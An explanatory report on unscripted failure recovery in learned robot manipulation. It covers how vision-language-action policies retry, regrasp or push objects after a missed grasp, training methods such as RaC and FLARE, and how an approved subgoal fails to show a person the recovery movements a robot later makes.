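# Unscripted failure recovery in learned robot manipulation

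## What is an unscripted recovery, and what has a person approved when one happens?

Robot manipulation is the use of robotic arms and hands to grasp, carry, fold and assemble things. Factory arms have done such work since the 1960s by repeating fixed motions in surroundings that engineers arranged for them. Some newer robots run on a neural network that has learned from recordings of people doing the task, and they sometimes respond to their own mistakes in ways that nobody programmed. For example, a robot may open its gripper and reach again after missing an object, or set down a part that has slipped and grasp it from another side.

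A recovery is any action after a failure that makes it possible to complete the task. It is unscripted when no engineer specified it as the response to that failure. Unscripted recoveries make robots more useful, but they weaken one obvious safeguard, which is having a person read and accept the robot's plan before it moves. Such a plan lists the results to reach, so the person who accepts it has not seen the recovery the robot uses to reach them.

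### How a learned policy moves a robot

A policy is the learned program that turns camera images and the robot's state (its joint angles and how far the gripper is open) into movements. Most policies start from demonstrations, which are recordings of a person steering the robot through a task, usually by remote control. Imitation learning adjusts the policy until it reproduces the actions in those recordings. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026), a survey of 89 works, reports that several groups have taught a policy a new task with about 50 demonstrations; the general-purpose model π0 learned from roughly 10,000 hours of robot data. In reinforcement learning, the robot tries the task itself, a reward scores the outcome, and training makes the better-scoring actions more likely.

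Many current policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which are large policies that take images and a written instruction and output robot movements. Developers start with a network already trained on web images and text to answer questions about pictures, then train it further on robot data. The network therefore begins robot training with some knowledge of what a word like "mug" refers to and what mugs look like.

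A rollout is one complete run of a policy on a task. During a rollout, the policy usually outputs an action chunk, a short sequence of movements that the robot carries out before the policy takes in new images. GR00T N1, NVIDIA's model for humanoid robots, produces 16 actions at a time and issues 120 a second, so a full chunk lasts a little over an eighth of a second. Chunks reduce the build-up of small errors, which matters because a policy tends to act well only in familiar states, meaning situations like those in its training data. But the policy can't see what happens during a chunk, so if the fingers miss a handle early on, the robot may still carry out the remaining movements as if they had caught it.

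### The plan a person reads and the policy that moves the arm

Some robots use a single network to turn instructions into motion, which leaves no intermediate steps for a person to read. Kadam and Parsa advise adding a second level for developers who need readable steps, live corrections from users or a long memory. In a two-level robot, a slower model called the planner uses a view of the scene to propose the next subgoal, which is one step of a plan stated as a result to reach, such as "mug on shelf". A faster policy then chooses the movements to reach it.

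Google DeepMind's robots work this way. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, describes a reasoning model that works out the steps, hands them to a VLA, tracks progress and corrects itself if a step fails. In an earlier version, as Google DeepMind (2025) explained, the reasoning model gave the VLA an instruction in ordinary language for each step. The product page for Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* still lists a VLA and a separate planning model. Nothing in the design obliges anyone to ask a person's permission, but the sentence that passes between the levels is the natural place to ask. If a person accepts the list of subgoals before the robot moves, that list is the approved plan. (A robot can have a slow and a fast part without offering this. In GR00T N1 the slow part sends the fast part a string of numbers that no person can read.)

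Kadam and Parsa write the split as a product of two probabilities, which in words comes to this:

> chance of these movements = chance that the planner picks this subgoal, given the images so far and the instruction × chance that the policy picks these movements, given the current images, the robot's state and the subgoal

The approver sees the subgoal, which the first factor produces. The second factor produces the movements, which depend on images that do not exist yet at the time of approval. After a missed grasp, the images change but the subgoal does not, so the policy produces new movements under the old approval. *τ0-VLA* (2026) has the same split between a high level that determines which subtask is appropriate now and a low level that determines how to execute it. A planner that responds to a failure with a new subgoal, such as "move vase to table", produces new text that somebody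 could check, but a policy that recovers under the existing subgoal does not.

"Mug on shelf" specifies where the mug ends up, but not what the robot touches on the way, how hard it presses, which path the arm follows or how many times it tries.

A plan can specify much more than that. Schroder, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *SHRIMP*, built an interface in which a language model drafts a plan from ready-made robot actions, and the user inspects it, edits it and watches it in a physics simulation before the real arms move. In this interface, "pick and place" consists of nine smaller steps: seven moves of the hand to stated positions, one closing of the gripper and one opening. In a study with 35 people, the interface gave users a stronger sense of control and a clearer view of the robot's plan than a version that hid the plan. A person who approves a SHRIMP plan has approved something close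 to a path, but the user sets no grip force, and none of the nine kinds of action in the system's vocabulary is a retry. A learned policy has no such list of positions to show beforehand, because it chooses them as it goes.

Time often limits the number of attempts a robot can make. LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tabletop tasks, ends a rollout after a fixed number of control steps. The usual limits leave as few as fifteen spare steps on the longest tasks. *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack* (2026) doubles these limits, to as many as 1,040 steps, so that the robot has time to go wrong and recover. Because the limit applies to steps rather than attempts, the robot can make one slow reach or a dozen quick ones.

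### Scripted and unscripted recovery

A scripted recovery is a rule that an engineer wrote, such as "if the gripper is empty, return to the start position and repeat." Anyone who reads the rule knows what triggers it, where the arm will go and, if the engineer limited the number of attempts, when the attempts will stop.

*HELM* (2026) uses a similar rule. In one simulated example, a robot must open a drawer, put a pen inside and close the drawer. At step 23, the pen has shifted. A checking module estimates the chance of failure at 0.81, above the set threshold, so a controller returns the robot to a checkpoint saved at step 18, and the VLA grasps the pen on its second attempt. *Backtrack* likewise adds a failure predictor and a backtracking controller to an otherwise unchanged VLA. Both systems are hybrids because engineers decided when the robot goes back, but the learned policy still controls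 the second grasp.

An unscripted recovery follows no such rule. The policy receives an image of a mug that is not in the gripper and outputs movements, exactly as it did for the first reach. Nobody can look up the trigger or the response, because both are spread over the network's weights. A recovery can be unscripted even when developers wanted it. In *RaC*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) had people demonstrate recoveries for the policy to learn instead of engineering a rewind. For them, a recovery segment only brings the robot back to a familiar state, and a separate correction segment then completes the step. This report calls both recoveries, and both are unscripted when the policy later performs them by itself.

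Recoveries by robots that write their own control code fall between scripted and unscripted. Kadam and Parsa mention Gemini 4 Argon, a Google model from October 2026 that plans a task, then writes and runs code to move the arm. A recovery in that code is scripted, but no engineer wrote it, and an approver is no better off than with an unscripted recovery unless somebody reads the code before it runs.

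### What recoveries look like

In *LIBERO-RECOVER*, a collection of 2,178 simulated failures, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) define a failure as recoverable when the robot's own action has changed the situation, the goal is unmet, carrying on as before will not reach it, and some other sequence of actions still could. They grade failures by how much the robot has to put right. At the lowest level, it can repeat the action. At the second, it must adapt the action to a slightly altered scene; at the third, it must restore an object that the failure displaced; and at the fourth, it must deal with something outside the task that is now in the way. The behaviours below are roughly in that order.

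- Retry: the robot attempts the failed action again on an object that has hardly moved. The fingers open, the arm draws back a little and comes in along much the same line.
- Regrasp: a retry in which the hand takes hold of the object anew, often from another side, at another angle or with the other hand.
- Pushing: the fingers or the side of the gripper press on an object and slide it without holding it. When the object meets something fixed, that surface can act as an extra finger and hold it still.
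- Dragging: the hand grips or hooks the object, but the table still carries its weight. Friction acts along the whole path, and a tall object can tip.
- Backing up: the arm returns to an earlier position, with or without the object, through whatever now occupies the space behind it.
- Undoing an earlier step: the robot reverses something it had already achieved, for instance by pulling out a part it had inserted, so that it can do the step again. Hu and colleagues note that recovery segments may undo progress in this way.
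- Clearing an obstruction: the robot moves an object that the task never mentioned.

In April 2026 the company Generalist's *GEN-1* described a robot that sorts car parts into kits and sometimes knocks a washer loose in its grip. The robot may set the washer down and pick it up again, push it partway into a slit to shift its hold, or use its other hand. In August the company's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* reported on a model that had learned to put a block into a bowl. When a sheet of paper covered the bowl, the robot removed the paper and sometimes put it back afterwards, although the five minutes of recordings for that task contained no paper.

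These are a developer's accounts of its own product. They show that such behaviours occur, but they don't include rates, so we can't tell how often a robot improvises well or badly. Generalist's claim that the much larger pretraining data contained nothing similar is also hard to check, and for the paper the company itself adds "to the best of our knowledge". It concedes that emergent behaviours can be a strength but "at times a liability", since success in robotics depends partly on what the robot should not do.

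### The mug, the wall and the vase

Suppose a full mug of coffee stands on a kitchen counter, close to the wall. The counter runs level into an open shelf that holds a vase. The planner proposes one subgoal, to put the mug on the shelf beside the vase, and a person accepts it. The gripper misses the handle, then pushes the mug against the wall to get a grip and drags it past the vase to the free space on the other side.

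| What the robot does | Kind of movement | Could the approver have foreseen it? |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches for the handle | First attempt | Yes. The robot has to take hold of the mug somehow. |
| Closes on air | Failure | Yes, as a possibility. Anyone who has watched a robot arm expects some misses. |
| Pushes the mug against the wall and closes on it there | Pushing, then a regrasp | No. The subgoal mentions neither a push nor the wall. |
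| Drags the mug past the vase | Dragging | In part. The subgoal names the vase, so the hand was bound to come near it. A person would picture a mug coming down from above, not one sliding past the base of the vase. |
| Lets go beside the vase | End of the step | Yes. This is what the person approved. |

The right-hand column is a judgement about what an attentive person with no special training could foresee. A technician who had worked with the same policy for a month might have expected the wall. What the approver can foresee therefore depends on both the wording of the subgoal and their experience with the robot.

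The scene is invented, but the push against the wall serves the same purpose as Generalist's slit, and the awkward drag has a plausible cause. A robot that has pinned a mug to a wall and closed its gripper on it may have a grip good enough to slide the mug but too weak to lift it. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, point out that a gripper can close without securing a cup, and that you can't tell why from the miss alone. The robot's estimate of the cup's position may have been out of date, the grasp may have been poor, or the movement may have come too late.

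The main score in LIBERO-Recover depends only on whether the original goal holds in the final state. If it does, the rollout counts as a success whether the robot lifted the mug cleanly or scraped it along the wall and spilled half the coffee. The second case is an unsafe success, meaning a rollout that completes the task but breaks a safety requirement on the way.

### What counts as harm

Harm here includes injury to people, damage to objects or to the robot itself, and states that nobody can undo. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) use a similarly broad definition of safety in *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*, a survey of robot manipulation over many steps. They define it as preventing, detecting and limiting failures that can lead to physical harm, object damage, broken constraints or irreversible task states. They divide safety into four categories, and handling the mug can go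 wrong in each of them.

Physical safety concerns harm to people, the robot, the objects it handles and the surroundings, such as a scald, a strained wrist joint, a chipped mug or a scraped wall. Procedural safety means following the task's order, preconditions and constraints, and staying in states that the robot can recover from. Coffee running into a wall socket violates procedural safety even if the mug arrives. Operational safety means avoiding the point where the robot can no longer justifiably carry on alone, and a third attempt on a wet, slippery mug may be past that point. The fourth category, semantic safety, covers hazards in the instruction or in how the system interprets it, including constraints that somebody left out. In the example, the subgoal omitted the requirement to keep the mug upright.

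Kim and colleagues draw two distinctions that matter for recoveries, between a plan and its execution and between robustness and safety. Even a formally verified plan does not imply safe contact, because the proof covers the plan's logic and not the physical contact that causes damage. Robustness, the ability to keep performing under disturbance, counts as evidence of safety only when the test ties it to a hazard such as a collision or excessive force. A high recovery rate is evidence of robustness. It measures how often the mug reaches the shelf, but spills and broken vases would have to be counted separately.

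## Why does a robot try again when nobody programmed it to?

Most recordings used for imitation learning show the task going well, and they rarely show what to do after a missed grasp. A robot that has only imitated such recordings should therefore be unable to recover when something goes wrong, and many robots are. The reasons for expecting this also indicate what has to be true when a robot does recover.

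### How small errors grow

No policy copies a person perfectly. If the robot's hand arrives a centimetre to the left of where the demonstrator's hand would have been, the next image differs a little from anything in the recordings. The next movement is then slightly less reliable, and the hand drifts further, which researchers call compounding error.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the classic bound on the damage. Divide a task into T decisions and charge each one a cost between 0 (fine) and 1 (as bad as possible). Let ε be the chance that the policy chooses differently from the expert, measured in the situations that the expert got into. If J is the average total cost of a run, then

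> J(policy) ≤ J(expert) + T² × ε

The chance of at least one wrong choice in T decisions is at most T × ε. After a wrong choice, the robot may be somewhere no demonstrator ever was, and each of up to T decisions can then add the maximum loss of 1. The expected total loss is therefore at most T × ε × T, or T² × ε.

Suppose a policy receives new images twice a second, like the one Hu and colleagues trained, and ε is one in a thousand. A 50-second task then takes 100 decisions. The chance of a slip is at most 10%, and a slip can spoil at most 100 decisions, so on average at most 10 decisions are spoiled. If the task lasts twice as long, both factors double and the limit rises to 40.

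That is a worst case, but some problems behave this way. Ross and colleagues cite the example of a program that predicts each item of a sequence from the item before it, so a wrong prediction feeds into the next. With the same ε, their formula gives about 4.7 mistakes over 100 items and 17.7 over 200.

They also prove a bound of u × T × ε, which grows only in proportion to the length of the task. The term u is the most that one wrong choice can add to the cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If an expert could recover within a few steps, u stays small however long the task is. But ε now has to be small in the situations the policy itself gets into, including those that follow its mistakes.

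| Extra cost when ε is one in a thousand | 100 decisions | 200 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Gentler bound, if a wrong choice costs the expert at most 5 (u = 5) | 0.5 | 1 |
| Sequence-prediction example | 4.7 | 17.7 |
| Classic bound | 10 | 40 |

Demonstrations without mistakes don't guarantee that a policy will act well in unfamiliar states. To collect the missing data, DAgger, a training method that Ross and colleagues introduced, runs the partly trained policy, asks the expert for the right action in each state the policy reaches, and adds the answers to the training set. A policy trained only on demonstrations lacks the guarantee that DAgger provides, but it may still do much better than the classic bound, which allows for the worst possible action in every unfamiliar state.

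### Looking again

A policy can retry even if it has no representation of failure. *FLARE* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes current VLAs as lacking history, which means that they choose each action chunk from the present image and the instruction. If the gripper misses the mug and the arm drifts back with its fingers open, the cameras again show a mug on the counter and an empty hand in front of it, as they did before the first reach. In the training recordings, a reach follows that picture, so the policy outputs a reach. This looks like a second attempt to a bystander, but the policy computes it the same way as the first.

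The robot's second reach can differ slightly from its first even when the picture is the same, because many VLAs, including π0 and its successor π0.5, start from random numbers and refine them into movements. Larchenko, Zarin and Karnatak (2025), in *Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model*, found that this randomness worked surprisingly well when their robot had to keep searching for something, though the robot could also search the same area repeatedly. Small variations may not help if a miss has a lasting cause, such as a misaligned camera. Yu and Qiu (2026), in *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101*, tested four policies on a cheap tabletop arm. One of their four categories of failure is the "repetition loop", in which the robot repeats itself without getting closer to the goal.

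How often the robot looks matters as well. Larchenko and colleagues ran the predicted movements 1.3 times faster than the demonstrators had made them, since quicker movements leave time for more looks and more attempts. But looking more often can do harm. In *What Training Robot Policies Taught Me About Emergent Capabilities and Control*, an engineering student at the University of Toronto describes a simulated household robot that did three times better when it carried out 50 actions between looks, about two seconds of movement, than when it replanned at every step. The student attributes this to the policy having no memory of what it was doing, so that it kept changing course halfway.

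The best test of the idea that a familiar picture can trigger a retry was a by-product of a competition. Larchenko and colleagues won the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, in which teams trained a simulated two-armed robot on wheels to do 50 household tasks. After a missed grasp, their robot often got stuck with its gripper closed on nothing. The recorded demonstrations hardly ever show a gripper opening after closing on air, so the policy had almost nothing to imitate. The team therefore wrote a rule by hand that fully opens the gripper if it is closed at a stage where no demonstrator had it closed. On 13 tasks, with three runs of each, the average score rose by a factor of 2.2.

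That rule does not include a command to reach again. It restored the picture of an open, empty hand near an object, and the learned policy produced the second grasp. The team, the Robot Learning Collective, reports on its project page that robust recoveries followed. Thirty-nine runs are a small sample, and the score counts goals met rather than retries, so the evidence linking the opened hand to the second grasp is what the team saw in the runs.

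### Repairs in the recordings

People who control robots make mistakes too, and their fixes become training data unless someone edits them out of the recordings. Hu and colleagues examined a 1% sample of DROID, a widely used collection of robot recordings. They found at least one recovery, which they define narrowly as a return to a familiar state, in 3.68% of episodes. They also found at least one correction, which moves the task forward from the point where things went wrong, in 16.58% of episodes.

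A policy can learn to back off and regrasp from these episodes, just as it learns to grasp. This recovery is unscripted, but it copies something a person did. Episodes with a correction outnumber those with a return by more than four to one, so a policy that imitates them would probably push on from an awkward position more often than it retreats to a good one. Hu and colleagues consider returns too scarce in ordinary data and deliberately collect more.

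Other collections leave the repairs out. The BEHAVIOR Challenge supplied 10,000 recordings, totalling more than 1,200 hours, and its organisers state that strict quality control left no failed grasps or accidental collisions. Larchenko and colleagues report that operators worked through each task in steps. When an operator failed a step, the simulation went back to the start of it, which removed both the failed attempt and any repair from the recording. The team found the data so idealised that a small deviation often made the model freeze or move at random.

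Recoveries that appear after training on such data need another explanation.

### Borrowing from other tasks

Larchenko and colleagues compared models trained on a single task with the same kind of network trained on all 50 tasks. The single-task models showed no recovery behaviour, while the 50-task model showed a wide range, such as picking up objects that had fallen. Some of the tasks require the robot to squat and take an item off the floor, so a dropped cup is fairly similar to situations in the 50-task model's training data, even if the cup stayed off the floor in every recording of the cup task. The model received only a learned code for each task, not written instructions, so shared wording such as "pick up" can't explain the transfer.

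This is the strongest evidence so far that varied data can produce recovery, but the team presents its report as an account of a competition entry rather than a research paper, and it gives no recovery rates. The amount of training may also matter, as well as the variety. The 50-task model trained for 15 days on eight GPUs, and on its project page the team attributes recovery to a multi-task model "trained sufficiently long". The team also built on π0.5, whose training data may contain retries. But if the single-task models started from the same weights, that earlier training can't explain why only the 50-task model recovered.

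Reopening the gripper after closing it on air hardly transferred. After training on 50 tasks, the robot sometimes did this, but too rarely to raise the success rate much, which is why the team needed its rule. The difference fits the explanation. A cup on the floor resembles the start of some other task, whereas a gripper closed on nothing resembles almost no moment in any of the 50, so the policy had few relevant examples to learn from.

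*One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues, 2026), the follow-up a year later, is harder to interpret. The team trained one model on 100 tasks and 20,000 recordings. On the 50 original tasks, the score rose from 0.260 to 0.371, where 1 means that every goal was met, even though each run had less time. Yet a single failed grasp still ended many runs. Adding recordings of recoveries improved single tasks at small scale, but the team reports that longer ordinary training then closed most of the gap. The robot may have learned to recover, or it may have missed less often, and the scores don't distinguish between the two.

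Recovery also depends on factors other than the task recordings. Yu and Qiu trained their four policies further on the same recordings, 100 for each of four tasks, then ran 320 trials on the physical arm. The policies varied substantially in their ability to recover. Since all four had the same task recordings, the variation must have come largely from other factors, such as earlier training, network design or the training method. In 2025 Hu and colleagues wrote that it was unclear whether recovery emerges systematically in VLAs. Evidence since then suggests that it depends on both the model and the kind of failure.

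### Did any demonstration contain a retry?

The Toronto student makes a bolder claim about another entry in the 2025 competition, a model trained on 22 of the tasks. When the model missed a grasp, it backed up, reoriented and tried again, and after hitting a door frame it changed its angle of approach. The student says these behaviours "weren't present in any training demonstration".

Establishing that would take a search, and the student doesn't describe one. There are 4,400 recordings to check, 200 for each of 22 tasks. The organisers labelled the steps and supplied the true state of the objects alongside the video, so a program could flag every recording in which the gripper closes, the object stays put and the gripper closes again, and every recording in which the robot touches a door frame and backs away. A person would then watch the flagged clips. The search would also have to cover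 any robot data used in the model's earlier training. The most convincing test would be to delete any examples found, retrain the model and see whether it still retried.

The claim is still plausible, because the organisers say they excluded failed grasps and collisions, though that standard doesn't show how many slipped through. The 2026 data reuses the 2025 recordings and adds 50 new tasks. Larchenko and colleagues write that it contains "almost no recoveries", yet their procedure for dividing recordings into stages allows for retries. Those retries may all belong to the new tasks. We can therefore say that the student's training data contained very few retries, but not that it contained none.

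Even if a search of the recordings found no example of the behaviour, the robot may only have combined familiar movements in a new order. A wheeled robot reverses, turns and approaches objects during ordinary housework, so the recordings almost certainly show all three. Once the robot had backed away, seeing the object again could have been enough to start another approach.

The retries also did little to raise the score. The student reports a final score of 1.78%, while the BEHAVIOR Challenge's *Challenge Leaderboard* lists the winners at about 26%. No row of that provisional table shows 1.78%, so it isn't clear which entry the student describes. The account is good evidence that a robot trained on nearly clean data can try again, but we can't tell from it how often the robot did so or how often a second attempt worked.

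### Why the robot often carries on instead

Looking again helps only if the policy responds to the right part of the picture, and Zhao and colleagues argue that clean demonstrations teach it to respond to the wrong part. They distinguish the state of the objects from the state of the robot, meaning the arm's pose and the gripper. A person demonstrating a task tends to grasp a cup the same way each time and carry it along much the same path, so each arrangement of objects in the recordings goes with a narrow range of arm poses. A policy could therefore judge progress from either the objects or the arm and predict the demonstrator's next action equally well.

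After a missed grasp, the mug is still on the counter, but the arm has gone through the motions of grasping and may already be where it would normally put something down. A policy that relies on the position of the objects will reach for the mug again. One that relies on the position of the arm will move on to placing and open its empty gripper over the shelf. Zhao and colleagues attribute the lack of retries in existing VLAs to this reliance on the arm's position, and they address it by adding training examples in which the arm starts from unusual poses.

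They use the term "retry" only when the objects are still in a state that some successful run passes through and only the arm is out of place. Recovering from a toppled cup doesn't count, because no successful run includes one. Even a policy that takes full account of the objects has then seen nothing similar in training, unless another task included a toppled cup.

The explanation in *FLARE* is an argument about data, but failures elsewhere fit it. The Toronto student's team trained a model that predicted held-out demonstrations very well but mostly jittered in place when they ran it. It had learned to continue whatever motion the joint positions implied, so it never learned to start one. The team fixed this by hiding the joint positions for part of the training, at first 60% of the time, so that the model had to use the images. (Images don't remove the problem entirely, since the cameras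 can usually see the arm.) Yu and Qiu classify the same habit on real hardware as "state mismatch", giving the example of a robot that tries to transport an object after failing to grasp it.

A robot can even succeed by continuing with the same action after it fails. Hu and colleagues trained one policy for a simulated assembly task only on complete demonstrations. Most of its successful runs were short, but in one unusually long run the arms kept applying excessive force, without backing off, until the part went in. That is not recovery under this report's definition, because the robot never did anything different after the failure.

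Developers can't easily tell before running a robot whether its policy will retry after a missed grasp or carry an empty hand to the shelf. During training, they usually check how well the policy predicts recordings kept out of the training set. Those recordings, like the ones in the training set, show the task done without mistakes, so both kinds of policy can get the same result. The student's team discovered its robot's retries only by watching it run.

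## How do demonstrations teach a robot to back up and retry?

Developers can demonstrate retries rather than leave them to chance. One way is to deliberately steer the robot into a mistake and then fix it. Hu and colleagues advise against this because the policy may not make the mistakes that a person stages. In their method, RaC, the policy controls the robot until it seems about to make a mistake, and then a person takes over.

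### Back up first, then finish the step

RaC first trains a policy on ordinary demonstrations of the whole task. In each later round, an operator watches the policy run while holding a virtual-reality controller. While the operator presses a button on the side of the controller, the robot follows the operator's hands. When the operator lets go, the policy regains control. After each round, the team adds the new recordings to the old ones and retrains the policy.

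Suppose the robot is putting a hanger into the collar of a shirt, and the hanger is about to miss. The intervention has four steps:

1. The operator presses the button.
2. The operator draws the gripper and the hanger back to a place from which earlier insertions began. This is the recovery segment.
3. The operator inserts the hanger into the collar. This is the correction segment.
4. The episode ends, although the shirt is not yet on the rack.

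Hu and colleagues define recovery and correction segments by where they end. If the operator takes over at time t, a recovery segment ends in a state similar to those the full demonstrations reached before t, while a correction segment ends in a state similar to those the demonstrations reached after t.

The method requires operators to follow every recovery segment with a correction segment and to end the episode once the intervention is over. If the episode continued, later steps would start from situations that a person had helped to create and that the policy might never reach alone. Hu and colleagues tested this second requirement separately on a simulated task, with operators free to intervene as they liked. Ending the episode after the intervention gave better results for the same amount of data than letting the policy continue.

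The dataset includes the person's movements during interventions and complete runs in which the policy finished the task without help. It excludes the policy's movements before a takeover, so the next policy learns what to do in the situation the mistake produced without learning to copy the mistake. Training doesn't label that situation as a failure. It only pairs an image, such as one of a hanger beside the collar, with a backward movement.

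The operator has to judge which states are common in the policy's training data. To help, software tracks the grippers in the overhead video of the first demonstrations and overlays a map of their usual positions on the operator's camera view. The map doesn't show how high the grippers were or how the shirt was lying.

Zhang (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement of Visuomotor Policies through Local Recovery Supervision*, used a trial rather than judgement to decide when a correction could end. In simulation, a software agent corrects a failure, and the current policy then tries to continue from where the agent stopped. If the policy can't, the simulator restores that point and the agent demonstrates more. After training on these corrections, π0 completed 88 of 100 simulated scenes, compared with 78 after equally long extra training on the original demonstrations.

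### Why returning is easier than succeeding

RaC uses the fact that backing up takes less precision than finishing a step, because the robot can return to any of many earlier states. Before an insertion, for example, a hanger can be almost anywhere above the shirt, but only a narrow range of positions puts it inside the collar. Hu and colleagues therefore expect the policy to learn the return from fewer examples than the step itself. Returning puts the robot in a situation for which it already has many demonstrations. It also lets the robot try again, and the more attempts it gets, the less likely it is to fail them all.

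The policy has a harder problem to learn when the operator only corrects, without backing up first. The operator demonstrates a special manoeuvre that gets the hanger in from the awkward position, and the policy must learn it from a few examples. The next awkward position may need a different manoeuvre.

The argument assumes that the robot can undo the failure. It applies when a hanger has slid past a shirt's collar, because the shirt is still lying there. If a mug of coffee has tipped over, moving the arm back doesn't undo the spill. In their own tests, Hu and colleagues stop a trial when the robot reaches a failure that it can't undo.

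*ARMADA* (2025) also supports returning to a good state before starting a correction. Its robot rewinds before a person corrects it, so the person demonstrates from an easier position. Without the rewinding, further training improved the policy noticeably less. This result doesn't show whether a policy can learn the return by imitation.

### Operators tend to push on

DAgger relied on an expert, but people find it hard to choose the right movement while they aren't fully in control. In *HG-DAgger*, Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) therefore let the expert take complete control from the policy and hand it back when ready. They tested the method on a car that had to weave between stationary vehicles. When the car entered a state that looked unsafe, the expert steered it back to a safe one, and only the expert's actions went into the training data.

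Kelly and colleagues call these stretches "recovery trajectories", so returning to safety was part of the original design. But when Hu and colleagues gave operators the same freedom in a simulated assembly task, the operators mostly continued the task instead of returning to safety. They recorded about three frames of correction for each frame of recovery, and the ratio rose to ten to one in later rounds. With the rule that pairs recovery with correction, they recorded only one to two frames of correction per frame of recovery.

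A likely reason is that a driver can steer back into the lane while still moving down the road, whereas a person guiding a hanger has to choose between correcting and moving forward. Backing away from the collar feels like losing progress.

### Five hours of data against 89

Hu and colleagues tested RaC on three tasks with a physical two-armed robot: hanging a shirt, sealing a container by snapping down four tabs, and packing a burger into a takeaway box. They simulated a fourth task, assembling three parts. Each evaluation had 60 trials for the physical tasks and 100 for the simulated one. A trial counted as a success only if the robot completed every step.

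The robot succeeded at hanging a shirt in 78.3% of trials after training on five hours of data. An earlier system, ALOHA Unleashed, reached 75.0% on a closely matched task after training on 5,345 demonstrations, or about 89 hours of data at an estimated one minute each.

The two success rates are too close to show that either method is better. With 47 successes in 60 trials, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 66% to 87%. Hu and colleagues' project page has an uncut recording of a full evaluation with 48 successes. The saving in data is the more important result, but its size depends on the comparison. ALOHA Unleashed used a different robot and different operators. When Hu and colleagues collected ordinary demonstrations on their own robot, RaC needed at most half as much data for the same performance. It also beat HG-DAgger on the real tasks.

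Even that comparison leaves out some of the operators' work. Somebody has to watch the policy's runs in case they go wrong, but the runs it finishes unaided enter the dataset without counting towards the budget for human data.

### Do more recoveries bring more success?

Hu and colleagues also claim that a robot's success rate rises in proportion to the number of recoveries it makes. They compare this to language models that answer better when they reason for longer. For the policy from each successive training round, they plotted the average number of recovery attempts in successful evaluation runs against the policy's success rate. The relationship was close to a straight line.

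Each point on that line is a different policy. The later policies had more training data of every kind, including corrections, so any skill that improved with training would show a similar pattern. The count also leaves out failed runs, so if a robot backs up nine times and still doesn't hang the shirt, those nine recoveries aren't counted.

If only successful runs are counted, the average number of recoveries per run is almost certain to rise as a policy learns to recover. A policy that can't recover succeeds only when nothing goes wrong, so its successful runs contain no recoveries. Once it can recover, some runs that would have failed succeed instead, and these raise the average. The robot does succeed after recoveries, often several in one run, but the data don't show that a given policy would succeed more often if it recovered more. One could test this by ending a single finished policy's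 runs after zero, one, two or more recoveries and comparing the success rates.

Some recoveries serve no purpose. *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of collecting corrections for a physical arm. In the first, the operator watched the robot and stepped in when an error occurred or looked likely. In the second, the operator wore a headset that displayed the policy's next 1.5 seconds of movement in the room, and stepped in before the robot carried out the error.

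The team then counted unnecessary recoveries, which are recovery-like movements made when nothing had gone wrong. Policies trained by HG-DAgger on the first kind of correction made 214 such movements in 120 successful runs, while those trained on the second kind made 21 in the same number of runs. Jiang and colleagues attribute the difference to the share of recoveries in the data, because a policy that imitates more recoveries is more likely to make unnecessary ones. They did not test RaC, which deliberately raises that share.

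Recoveries were still useful as training data. With HG-DAgger, early corrections alone gave a higher success rate than recoveries alone on two tasks, a lower one on a third and the same on the fourth. A mixture of the two did best on all four. So removing every recovery from the data would reduce the robot's pointless movements, but would also remove examples that help it finish the task.

### Random disturbances and a library of resets

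RaC needs a person beside the robot in every round. In FLARE, Zhao and colleagues use a computer to generate most of the retry examples. They need examples in which the arm is in the wrong place but the objects are fine, so that the policy stops relying on the arm's position.

Software cuts demonstrations into steps, such as grasping a mug and placing it. Between two steps it inserts a perturbation, a random movement that shifts the gripper by up to half a metre and turns it by up to 45 degrees. A bridging segment then brings the gripper back to the pose where the next step starts. The policy trains on the bridging segment and the step that follows, but never on the perturbation. This process turns ten human demonstrations of a task into 500.

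The software draws the bridging segment as a straight line between two poses, without planning around obstacles. Zhao and colleagues accept the occasional invalid example this produces because they expect the variety to help more than the noise hurts. So a robot may learn a retreat path that no person has looked at.

Moving the arm doesn't help if an object has fallen over or jammed. For these cases the team trains reset skills, each of which restores one kind of object to a usable state. They run the policy hundreds of times, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose AI model, uses recordings of the failures to identify the object to reset and the moment when things went wrong. The simulator recreates that moment, people demonstrate putting the object right 20 times, and the software again expands the set to 500 demonstrations. While the robot works, an AI monitor checks the scene, switches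 to the matching reset skill if necessary, and then switches back to the task.

Across nine simulated tasks, FLARE succeeded in 84.0% of trials, compared with 72.2% for π0.5, the VLA it builds on. On a physical arm, with 40 trials per task, success at stacking three blocks rose from 62.5% to 75% (five more successes), and success at inserting a U-shaped block rose from 45% to 55% (four more).

Most of the improvement seems to come from the retries. On the four simulated tasks for which Zhao and colleagues tested the parts separately, π0.5 averaged 60.5%. Training on perturbations and bridging segments raised this to 70.0%, and the reset skills added another 3.5 points. The resets themselves often fail. The robot reopened a coffee machine's lid in 84% of trials but stood a toppled coffee pod upright in only 24%. The monitor is another weak point, since the average rose a further seven points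 when a person chose the resets instead.

### A separate policy for repairs

*Recova* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses one policy to do the task and a second only to repair the scene, following a written instruction such as "push the stuck ring down".

The first repairs come from a simulation. A coding agent, which is a language model that writes, runs and revises programs, rebuilds the robot's workstation as a digital twin. It adjusts the positions of the objects and the physics of contact until a recorded movement looks the same in the twin as it did on camera. The agent then attempts the task in the twin. When an attempt fails, it identifies a repair, writes a program to carry it out, and saves the repair as training data if it succeeds. The agent developed 25 repair skills for four tasks (packing a pencil box, stacking rings on a peg, drawing mahjong tiles, and discarding them).

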